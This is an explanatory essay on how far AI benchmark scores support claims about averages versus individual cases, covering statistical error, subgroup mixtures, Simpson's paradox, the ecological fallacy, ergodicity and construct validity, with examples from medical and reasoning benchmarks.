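# Population-level validation and per-case validity in AI evaluations

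## What an evaluation score can be evidence for

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of questions, prompts or tasks, grades the results, and usually reports the average grade as a score. Each question, prompt or task is an *item*, and a fixed set of items that many people run on many systems is a *benchmark*. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. Regulators can also use them, since Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk. Reuel cites this in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?* to show how much now depends on benchmarks.

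Few people who use an evaluation score care about the test items themselves. A hospital wants to know about its own patients, and a patient wants to know about the one answer on the screen. *Population-level validation* is evidence that a score supports a claim about an average or a ranking over a stated population of items, users or models. *Per-case validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports the same claim about one case. An evaluation can have strong population-level validation but weak per-case validity, and it is hard to work out when evidence about the average justifies a claim about a single case.

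### From items to a decision

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health with members of the public or clinicians. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, a language-model pipeline wrote most of them from types of situation that physicians had listed. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation. A second language model, the judge, compares the reply with a rubric, a list of criteria for that conversation. Each of the benchmark's 48,562 criteria carries points, which are negative for harmful behaviour. A reply's grade is the points it earned as a share of the points available, and the model's score is the mean grade over the conversations.

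A person then reads the average as a claim about the model and acts on it. In spring 2026, OpenAI reported results on HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench aimed at clinicians' work. In the chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and replies written by physicians scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

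The weakest claim from those numbers is that GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.7 on this test, which requires the 1.1-point gap to be larger than chance would produce. The claim that GPT-5.4 has more clinical skill is stronger, because clinical skill is a *construct*, an attribute that the test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. The scores would have to rise and fall with skill rather than with, say, the ability to cover rubric points. The Decoder raises a similar doubt about how much of the eleven-point gap between GPT-5.4 alone and GPT-5.4 in the product comes from the clinical setup and how much from the benchmark's design. A clinic considering buying the product needs a still stronger claim, that it will work with that clinic's patients and records and with its staff reading the replies, but the average includes no data from that clinic.

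### Validity belongs to the claim

Specialists in human testing have long applied the word *validity* to the claims made from a test rather than to the test itself. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly in 2014 by three American professional associations (AERA, APA and NCME), defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl had made the same point in 1955, writing that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues' *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025). So we can judge whether HealthBench is valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores.

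Reuel gives the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Anthropic reported a score of 87% for its model Claude Opus 4.5 and labelled it graduate-level reasoning. Readers might take the score as a measure of graduate-level reasoning, as a sign that the model can write a research paper, or as a sign that it can help with school homework. Reuel doubts the claim about reasoning because the questions cover only three subjects and answering a multiple-choice question need not involve reasoning.

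That doubt is no reason to throw the score away. Salaudeen and colleagues compare two claims about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a short step, because olympiad problems often draw on similar techniques. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is a much longer one. The same score can support the claim about the textbook and fail to support the claim about expertise, and the evidence needed grows with the distance between what the evaluator measured and what someone wants to say. (How anyone could show that a score measures reasoning is a dispute of its own.)

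Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the structure as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measurement of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of extra assumptions and $I$ is the inference. For a claim about new items of the same kind, it is enough that the test items played no part in building the model, that they are independent draws from one distribution, and that there are plenty of them. Claims about other benchmarks or about a construct add more assumptions. A decision adds others again: that the decision rule reflects what the outcomes are worth, treats subgroups fairly and does no wider damage. A clinic could therefore accept every claim about a model's skill and still have good grounds not to install it.

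An evaluation score that can't support a strong claim can often support a weaker one. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for image recognition, by repeating the original collection procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better much more securely than claims about how often a model will be right. The ranking is enough for a researcher choosing between two architectures, but it doesn't much help someone who needs to know the error rate.

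### Chance error and error about the target

The standard treatment of chance in evaluation scores comes from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller supposes that the items are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items, and that the evaluator wants the mean over that population. If each item is simply right or wrong, a model with average score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ independent items has a standard error of

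$$SE = \sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}.$$

A model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly scores 86%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 83% to 89%. To compare two models, Miller recommends subtracting their scores item by item. The same items tend to be hard for different models, and the subtraction removes that shared variation from the standard error.

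Small gaps between models' scores can be noise even on large benchmarks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published scores for nine older models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test of 14,042 questions. After correction for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only overall accuracies were public, so the reanalysis could not compare the models question by question. A paired analysis of that kind might well have found some of these gaps significant.

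The claim that model A beats model B on a benchmark can mean that A is more accurate on the benchmark's own fixed items, or that A is more accurate across the wider universe of similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes these two kinds of accuracy, using results from 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, its overview of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed items but not across the wider universe.

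Adding items shrinks all of these errors but doesn't correct an error in what the test measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from run to run. Its items were copied from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are exactly the ones that trained on that site, so the scores reflect memory for particular solutions. Using ten times as many items from the same site would narrow the interval around each score, but the scores would still reflect memory rather than coding ability.

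Measurement specialists call the consistency of a procedure its *reliability*. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable, in the example from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, and it is also wrong. A thermometer that jumps about at random is of no use for anything, which is why reliability is necessary for validity and cannot replace it. (Engineers use the word more broadly. When researchers at Princeton University told NIST in 2026 that accuracy is "necessary but insufficient" for judging AI agents, they drew on twelve reliability metrics from safety-critical engineering.)

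In a medical example from *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a judge scored treatment plans for nineteen rheumatology vignettes on two scales, then repeated the scoring. The two runs agreed well, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 and 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. But the judge rated the experts' plans above the AI's on one scale and level with or below the AI's on the other. Repeating the scoring cannot show which scale, if either, tracks the quality of care. That would require comparing the scores with independent experts' judgments or with patient outcomes.

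### What the average runs over

An average is always over something, and a single score usually mixes several populations.

A benchmark often has fewer independent items than questions. MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, has 2,500 questions, but these are 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language tends to fail it in others. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error for one set of results rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

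Repeated runs are another population, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. NIST compared a set of models on word problems about small tables and on judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. The models averaged about 83% on both tasks, but their results on the table problems were more consistent across attempts at the same question and varied more between questions. At one extreme, a model with an 83% average always gets the same 83% of the questions right and the rest wrong. At the other, it has an 83% chance of getting each question right. Asking again is useless in the first case but quite informative in the second. A mean over runs can also hide poor runs. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench drops by a third.

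HealthBench gives each conversation equal weight, so its mean score describes a population of users with the same mixture of questions, languages and levels of medical knowledge as the benchmark. A clinic with a different mixture would get a different mean from the same model, even if the model behaved the same way on each type of conversation.

The population of models is easier to forget. Evidence that a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones is evidence about the range of models that somebody tested. Stanford AIMS Lab shows how it can fail at the top of the range, using a simple statistical model in which a system's ability $\theta$ and an item's difficulty fix its chance $P_j$ of passing item $j$. Reliability at that ability is then

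$$\rho(\theta) = 1 - \frac{1}{I(\theta)\,\sigma^2}, \qquad I(\theta) = \sum_j P_j(1-P_j),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of ability among the models. Take 100 items and set $\sigma^2$ to 1. For a system with an even chance on every item, $I$ is 25 and reliability is 0.96. For a system that passes each item 98% of the time, $I$ falls to 1.96 and reliability to 0.49. The benchmark may deserve its good overall figure and still be a poor way to choose between the two best models, which is what most buyers want it for.

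### Three meanings of "case"

"Case" can mean a deployment setting, a subgroup of users or inputs, or a single query, and evidence that is good enough for one may be far too weak for another.

What a score is evidence for depends partly on the deployment setting. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) discuss software that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs of the eye. A 2016 study found high sensitivity and specificity against the judgement of ophthalmologists, and the disease has visible signs, so there is good reason to think the software detects what it should. They accept this as support for using the software for detection, but not for guiding referrals in a particular clinic, where image quality, missing clinical context and a different patient population could all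 change the result.

Suppose the clinic runs its own trial of a diagnostic system, and the system is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. That is decent evidence of its accuracy for the clinic's patients as a whole. Now suppose 20 of those patients described their symptoms in a second language, and the system was right for only 10 of them. Including them lowers the overall score only from just under 91% to 90%. And 20 patients are too few to estimate the system's accuracy for that subgroup with much precision, because the 95% interval around its 50% runs from roughly 28% to 72%.

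An average success rate is hard to apply to a single query partly because the query belongs to several populations, and the system may have a different success rate in each. A pregnant woman's question about chest pain, for example, belongs to the populations of all queries, queries about chest pain, and queries about chest pain from pregnant women. Mukundan and colleagues accept that population evidence can inform a forecast about an individual, but they want whoever relies on it to justify the choice of reference population. Their example is a job applicant who resembles past employees on every recorded feature but differs from them in unrecorded circumstances, which more data on the recorded features would not reveal.

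Sometimes an answer can be checked directly, without relying on the model's average performance. If a proof checker accepts a model's proof of a theorem, the proof is correct, even if the model fails on most other theorems. A patient who asks a model about chest pain has no such checker and has to rely on how the model performed for other people.

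## How a correct average can be wrong for particular cases

When a patient has to rely on how a model performed for other people, it matters which other people went into the average. Suppose that the items in an evaluation fall into types, such as routine and atypical. If type $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the items, and the model gets a fraction $a_k$ of that type right, its overall accuracy is

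$$a = \sum_k w_k a_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Whoever puts the test together sets the weights $w_k$.

### The mixture behind a score

A hypothetical model, Model A, gets 96% of routine items right and 36% of atypical ones. On a test where nine items in ten are routine, it scores 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%. A specialist clinic then uses it on queries of which 60% are atypical, and it gets 0.4 × 96% + 0.6 × 36% = 60% of them right. The model is the same and the 90% was correct for the test, but atypical items make up a much larger share of the clinic's queries.

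Now suppose the clinic could have bought Model B, which gets 92% of routine items and 62% of atypical ones right. Model B scores 89% on the test, one point behind Model A, and 74% in the clinic, fourteen points ahead. Model B loses 4 points on routine items and gains 26 on atypical ones, so the two models draw level when atypical items make up about 13% of the total. The clinic would not have to be very unusual to want Model B, and a test with 14% atypical items would already have ranked the models the other way round. (Rankings on real benchmarks can reverse too.)

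If the developer published accuracy by type, the clinic could redo the sum with its own weights. But a test of 500 items would contain only 50 atypical ones, and Model A's accuracy on those 50 would have a standard error of about 7 points. The 95% interval around the clinic's forecast of 60% would then run from roughly 52% to 68%, while the interval around the test score of 90% would extend less than 3 points either way.

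The forecast also assumes that the model's accuracy on each type of query is the same in the clinic as in the test. If the clinic's atypical queries are harder than the test's, which is one reason medical systems can do worse in use than in testing, reweighting the test results won't reveal it. The types also have to reflect what affects accuracy. Splitting queries into routine and atypical won't help much if accuracy depends instead on the language of the query.

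### Simpson's paradox

In that example each model is better at something. A total can also favour a model that is worse at everything, as with two more invented models:

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Model D | 95 of 100 (95%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) |

Model D beats Model C on both easy and hard prompts, yet loses by 30.5 points overall because 90% of its prompts were hard. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend within subgroups disappears or reverses in the combined data. If each model had received 500 prompts of each kind, Model C would have scored 65% and Model D 72.5%.

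The paradox can't arise between two models that answer the same items, because each type of item then has the same weight in both averages, and a model with higher accuracy on every type must have the higher average. This is a good argument for fixed benchmarks. The paradox can easily arise in records of ordinary use, where people may well save the more expensive model for their hardest work.

Comparing models within subgroups can also mislead. Suppose the prompts are turns in long conversations, and Model D's muddled early answers make the later turns harder. Those answers then contribute to its low total by giving it more hard turns, an effect that a comparison among hard turns only would miss. Evaluators therefore need to know why some prompts were hard.

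### Relations between people and within one person

Like an average success rate, a correlation across groups can be wrong for the individuals in them. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) compared two ways of correlating birthplace with literacy in the United States. Across individuals, people born in the country were slightly more likely to be able to read (a correlation of 0.118). Across states, the percentage of residents who were native-born correlated negatively with the percentage who were literate (−0.526). These figures can both be correct if immigrants were less literate on average but mostly lived in states where literacy was high. The *ecological fallacy* is to treat a correlation across groups as a fact about the individuals in them.

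It is easy to make the same mistake with rates. MATILDA's *Ecological fallacy*, a teaching page from Utrecht University, describes a hypothetical survey in which about 1% of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. A few teenagers may have attacks often and most may never have one, so we can't conclude that any given teenager has a 1% chance of an attack in any two weeks.

The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that much of his field had a related problem. Psychologists usually study how people differ from one another and then draw conclusions about how a single person works. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* (Lundh, 2023) quotes his view that this is legitimate only under very strict conditions, which real psychological processes hardly ever meet. The conditions are those of *ergodicity*, a concept from physics. Every person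 must follow the same statistical law (homogeneity), and that law must not change over time (stationarity).

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* explains ergodicity with a spreadsheet of 100 people measured on 100 occasions. If the process is ergodic, the average over all people on one occasion equals the average over all occasions for one person. If smoking were ergodic, everybody in a population with 20% smokers would smoke for 20% of their life.

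Correlations can even change sign between the two levels. Experienced typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, so across people speed goes with fewer errors. But any one typist who speeds up makes more errors. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, take this example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. On her supporting page *cross sectional correlation*, Hamaker analyses what happens when a researcher measures each person once. The resulting correlation $\rho$ between two variables $X$ and $Y$ blends the two levels:

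$$\rho = \eta_{BX}\,\eta_{BY}\,\rho_B + \eta_{WX}\,\eta_{WY}\,\rho_W.$$

Here $\rho_B$ is the correlation between people's typical values and $\rho_W$ is the correlation within a person. The shares of the variance in $X$ between and within people are $\eta_{BX}^2$ and $\eta_{WX}^2$, and likewise for $Y$. Suppose nine-tenths of the variance in both typing speed and errors lies between typists, and the correlation is −0.5 between typists and +0.5 within each typist. If a survey tests every typist once, the overall correlation will be 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4. This correctly describes the sample, but a typist who speeds up because of it will make more mistakes.

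An evaluator could make the same error about AI models. Models that write long answers might be more accurate than models that write short ones, while each model's longest answers might be the ones where it had the most trouble.

### How far individuals depart from the group

Fisher and colleagues tried to measure how large the problem is in practice. They reanalysed six published datasets in which researchers had recorded each person's mood or heart activity many times. Five had 63 to 83 people and one had 535. In one, 43 people with anxiety or depression and 35 healthy people rated their symptoms four times a day for 30 days. These repeated measurements let Fisher and colleagues calculate the same correlation both over time for each person and across people for each occasion.

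For 14 of the 15 variables, the two methods gave means within 7% of each other, but the correlations agreed less. Depressed mood and loss of pleasure correlated at 0.75 across people, but at only 0.47 within a person on average. Of nine such comparisons, four gave similar average correlations both ways and five did not. The correlations also varied more from person to person than from occasion to occasion, with standard deviations 2.1 to 4 times as large. (The abstract mistakenly calls this a ratio of variances.) For example, fear and avoidance were positively correlated across people on every occasion, but Lundh points out that a small portion of individuals avoided things less when they were more afraid.

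That ratio of 2.1 to 4 is weaker evidence than it looks. A correlation across 78 people changes little between occasions partly because it pools 78 people, so a larger sample would have made the ratio larger even if the individuals had been no different. Hamaker and Oisín Ryan objected in 2019 that the spread across occasions is a standard error and doesn't measure how much individuals differ. Fisher, Jeronimus and Medaglia (2019) answered in *Reply to Hamaker and Ryan* with an argument about the instability of the cross-sectional estimates over time.

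A fairer comparison is with chance. With about 130 reports per person, chance alone would spread individual correlations around 0.47 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The actual standard deviation was 0.23, and it was still 0.22 after Fisher and colleagues removed the carry-over from one report to the next. So these people did differ from one another, however one interprets the ratio.

More recent work with a much larger sample supports the same conclusion. In *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) analysed brain scans of more than 4,000 children and adolescents from an existing study of adolescent brain development. During the scans, the participants did a task in which they had to stop themselves from pressing a button. The researchers related brain activity to reaction time across participants,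 and then from trial to trial within each participant. In some brain networks, the two relations had opposite signs.

### Does a finding need ergodicity to carry over?

Fisher and colleagues write that group findings apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic. In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, Adolf and Fried object that this is too strict. A finding can also apply to individuals once researchers account for how people differ and change, which Adolf and Fried call conditional equivalence. If typists differed only in skill, a comparison among equally skilled typists would show that typing faster brings more errors, which is true for each of them. Randomised trials also help, because random assignment balances unobserved differences between the treatment groups. Researchers can then read the result as the effect on the average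 person, if that effect is stable over time.

I think this objection is right about the logic, but an average effect doesn't show how many people had the effect. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*, Speelman and McGann (2020) made up scores for 50 imaginary people who took a test twice. Two versions of the data had the same mean gain of 57.36 points, and a standard significance test gave p < 0.001 for both, but everyone improved in one version and six people got worse in the other. A teacher who knows nothing else about a student should still recommend whichever study technique has the higher average gain, but can't tell the student how likely it is to help. Speelman and McGann want researchers to report how many people showed the effect.

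Subgroups may offer a compromise between one overall average and a separate analysis of each case. In *When Average Isn't Good Enough*, Gloster, Nadler and colleagues (2024) followed 51 psychiatric inpatients for eight weeks and found that the average trend described individual patients' changes poorly. They then fitted a trend to each patient and grouped patients with similar trends. The groups helped to predict well-being after treatment. However, the study was small and left out patients with missing weekly reports, and the researchers chose the weights for the grouping partly by looking at the resulting plots.

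### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys in place of people, which directly tests whether answers that match a population also match its members. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) reviews the results. In early work, Argyle and colleagues gave a model the social and demographic backgrounds of real people, and its answers reproduced the distribution of opinion in many subgroups. They did not check the answers person by person, which is a very different test. If someone shuffled a perfect set of simulated answers among the members of each subgroup, every subgroup's distribution would stay the same, but the answers would match individual members no better than chance.

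Later studies looked at individuals. By Dahiya's account, Park and colleagues built a simulated respondent for each of 1,052 people from a two-hour interview and surveys. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For someone who repeats 80% of her answers, the simulation would match 68% of them. This is a good result for individuals, and it took far more information about each person than a demographic profile provides.

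Simulations built from another dataset, Twin-2K-500, reached an individual accuracy of 0.717, or 87.7% of the human ceiling. Dahiya defines this accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with each error expressed as a share of the distance between the ends of the scale (4 points on a five-point scale). The measure is generous because a simulator can score well without distinguishing one person from another. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a simulator that always answered 3 would be wrong by 1.2 points on average and score 0.70. Twin-2K-500 has its own mix of questions, so 0.70 isn't its baseline, but 0.717 is hard to interpret without knowing what that baseline is.

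A large follow-up study of the same people is more telling. On new material, the simulated answers correlated with the real ones at only about 0.20 on average, which corresponds to 4% of the variance, and they drifted towards the population mean. Dahiya also cites work in which many regression coefficients estimated from simulated answers differed in size from the human ones, or even in sign. A pollster could therefore get the average opinion right from simulated people and be wrong about who holds it. (Dahiya's company builds simulators of this kind and the paper presents one as an improvement, so the review has some reason to dwell on other simulators' weaknesses.)

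### When the average is enough

If a model gets 90% of every type of item right, it scores 90% however the types are weighted, so the score also holds for a user with an unusual mixture of queries. If accuracy varies by type but the deployment has the same mixture as the test, the average still correctly predicts the total number of right answers. Life insurers have used averages this way for centuries, setting premiums without knowing who will die that year. Dahiya traces the idea to John Graunt, who saw in London's bills of mortality in 1662 that deaths are regular in aggregate although nobody can predict the individual ones.

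Some decisions are about a whole population. A hospital choosing one model for all its patients should look at an average, though it may want to weight errors by the harm they do. Suppose its queries have the same mix of routine and atypical cases as the test on which Model A scored 90% and Model B 89%. Per 100 queries, Model A makes 3.6 errors on routine cases and 6.4 on atypical ones, while Model B makes 7.2 and 3.8. If an error on an atypical case does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as an error on a routine one, the hospital should choose Model B.

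## Whether a benchmark score measures the ability it names

The hospital's comparison of Model A with Model B treated every right answer as a sign of clinical skill. If the test mostly measures familiarity with exam questions, weighting its errors correctly won't help the hospital much. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to show that a test measures the construct it names, and their accounts require quite different evidence.

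### Four accounts of validity

Nobody can check an anxiety test against a person's true level of anxiety. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed that the tester work out what else would be true if the test measured anxiety, and check that. They called the system of expected relations a *nomological network*. In their made-up example, test X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Anxiety would explain this, but so would academic ambition. In further studies, X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, a pattern that fits anxiety better than ambition.

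Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, instead of simply calling it valid or invalid. For example, if creativity is defined to exclude knowledge, and a test meant to measure creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity.

The network also lets people make predictions about cases that nobody has studied. A counsellor often has to forecast behaviour in a new or unique situation, and can do so only through the construct. The counsellor reasons that X indicates anxiety, and that anxious people tend to behave in certain ways under this kind of pressure. Such a forecast is only as good as the laws in the network. Psychology's laws are loose, and Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have done the quantitative work that Cronbach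 and Meehl recommended. AI researchers have few comparable laws, apart from those that relate scores to a model's size.

Samuel Messick argued from the 1980s that evidence about what a test predicts and evidence about how well it covers its subject are both evidence about how to interpret the score. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues sum this up as "all validity is construct validity" in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025). Messick also treated the consequences of using a score as part of validity, which makes it harder to support a claim that the score is valid for one deployment. A triage model could measure urgency well and still do harm in a clinic where nurses stop examining the patients it ranks low.

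Michael Kane treated validation as an argument for a stated use. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow him in adding assumptions to a measurement to reach an inference. The evaluator gathers evidence for and against each assumption, then limits the inference to what the evidence supports. A claim about one clinic needs at least one more assumption than a claim about the average, namely that nothing about this clinic breaks the link between score and performance. Kane's method makes that assumption explicit so that critics can challenge it, but doesn't settle how much evidence is enough.

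*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) offers a simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation is not enough. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but measuring shoe size does not measure reading ability. This account treats validity as a property of the test, whereas Kane treats it as a property of the claim. The two accounts can still be combined, because evidence that reasoning ability causes the scores would be a very strong premise in a Kane-style argument.

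### Causes between test-takers and within one

The causal account does not extend to individual cases. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, had explained why a year earlier. Suppose a statistical model gives people at John's level of intelligence a 70% chance of passing an item. This could mean that John himself would pass it 70% of the time, or that 70% of the people at his level would always pass it and the other 30% never would. Data from many people who each answer once fit both interpretations equally well. To tell them apart, a tester would have to ask John the same question repeatedly and wipe his memory in between.

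The sentence "Einstein did well on the test because he was so intelligent" has the same problem as the typist example. A comparison between people doesn't show what happens within one of them, and Borsboom and colleagues call it a fallacy of division to assume that it does.

Unlike John's tester, evaluators of language models can ask the same question a hundred times, because a model normally has no memory of earlier conversations when it starts a new one. The repeated answers show how stable the model's answer is, as in NIST's comparison of two tasks with the same 83% average. But a model that has memorized the right answer could also give it a hundred times, so stability doesn't prove that the model reasoned its way to the answer.

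### Agreement, difference and format

Since causes are hard to observe, most work on benchmarks looks at correlations. Evidence is *convergent* when tests of the same construct agree, and *discriminant* when tests of different constructs agree less. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that tests may also agree because they share a method, and proposed measuring several constructs, each by the same several methods. The table of the resulting correlations is called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

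Suppose an evaluator tests many AI models on mathematical reasoning and on refusal of harmful requests, each once by multiple choice and once by written answers that a judge model grades. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Pair of tests | What they share | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (choice) and reasoning (written) | construct | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Refusal (choice) and refusal (written) | construct | 0.65 | 0.30 |
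| Reasoning (choice) and refusal (choice) | format | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Reasoning (written) and refusal (written) | format | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning (choice) and refusal (written) | neither | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning (written) and refusal (choice) | neither | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In Set 1, tests of the same construct agree well despite the change of format, so it is reasonable to read the scores as measures of reasoning and refusal. In Set 2, the scores depend more on format than on construct. A developer who compared a new multiple-choice refusal test only with older multiple-choice refusal tests would probably see high correlations and miss the problem. This matters to a company deploying a chatbot, which writes its replies, because the multiple-choice refusal score accounts for only about 9% (0.30²) of the variance in written refusals.

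### How often benchmark makers check

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how the makers of language-model benchmarks handle validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, then used a language model to screen out most of the 2,189 matches. A team of 29 experts checked the rest and coded the 445 papers that qualified.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested concepts such as harmlessness. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, the minimum needed for convergent evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, though even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions could count. These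 percentages are rough because agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference.

Some of these problems directly affect individual users. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore poor evidence of how it will do for a user whose numbers are large and awkward. The makers of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, described its scope and wrote the questions from scratch, but models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of school mathematics but are more doubtful when people treat it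 as a measure of logical reasoning.

### One general ability or several

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the constructs from the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, starts from the standard factor model

$$x = Lf + e,$$

where $x$ lists one AI model's scores on several tests, $f$ lists its unobserved abilities, $L$ holds the weight of each ability in each test, and $e$ is error. Convergent evidence is then two tests with large weights on the same ability, and discriminant evidence is a third test with a smaller weight on it.

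Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The subtasks correlated at 0.64 on average, and in a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance they shared. Larger models scored higher on this factor. Kearns concluded that it was largely a stand-in for size, and built a new version of the analysis in which size influences the abilities and scores respond to ability along an S-shaped curve. The two largest factors in the new version accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance.

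This may not be evidence that the general ability was an illusion, because the S-shaped curve seems to have split up the dominant factor, with little contribution from the size term. The thesis also reports a version with the curve but no information about size, and its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. Kearns's version predicted scores on a left-out subtask with a lower average error than an established rival (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. A buyer who wants a profile of a model's separate abilities can't yet rely on this one. All 19 subtasks were multiple-choice, so the analysis could not separate ability from format.

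Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of formats in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and labelled each benchmark with the construct it is meant to measure. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably because of output formatting, then compared the model rankings from every pair of the remaining benchmarks.

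Models that ranked high on one reasoning benchmark usually ranked high on others, which is good convergent evidence that the benchmarks measure a shared ability. But the same models tended to rank just as high on knowledge benchmarks. The researchers then tried to predict individual answers, using either one ability per model for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a passed item gets a higher predicted probability of success than a failed one. Separate abilities raised AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measured different things, the gain should have been larger for the mixed pair.

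These correlations still come from comparing models with one another. Developers who spend more on training tend to improve both knowledge and reasoning, and two abilities that always rise together will look like one. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability. The correlations don't rule out that a model could know every relevant drug interaction but fail to apply one of them to a particular patient.

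Safety benchmarks agreed much less. Pairs that shared the label "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" often had correlations near or below zero. The broad labels may explain some of this, and the researchers don't treat weak agreement as proof that a benchmark was badly constructed. The results strongly supported the distinction between refusal and over-refusal, which is wrongly turning down harmless requests. Treating the two as separate abilities improved prediction by 0.062, more than for any other pair of constructs.

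Format mattered too, as in Set 2 of the invented table. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared construct (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the analysis distinguished only between scoring by a judge model and all other formats, a shared construct no longer predicted agreement. But real benchmarks don't cover every combination of construct and format evenly, so this analysis can't separate their effects as cleanly as Campbell and Fiske's full design would.

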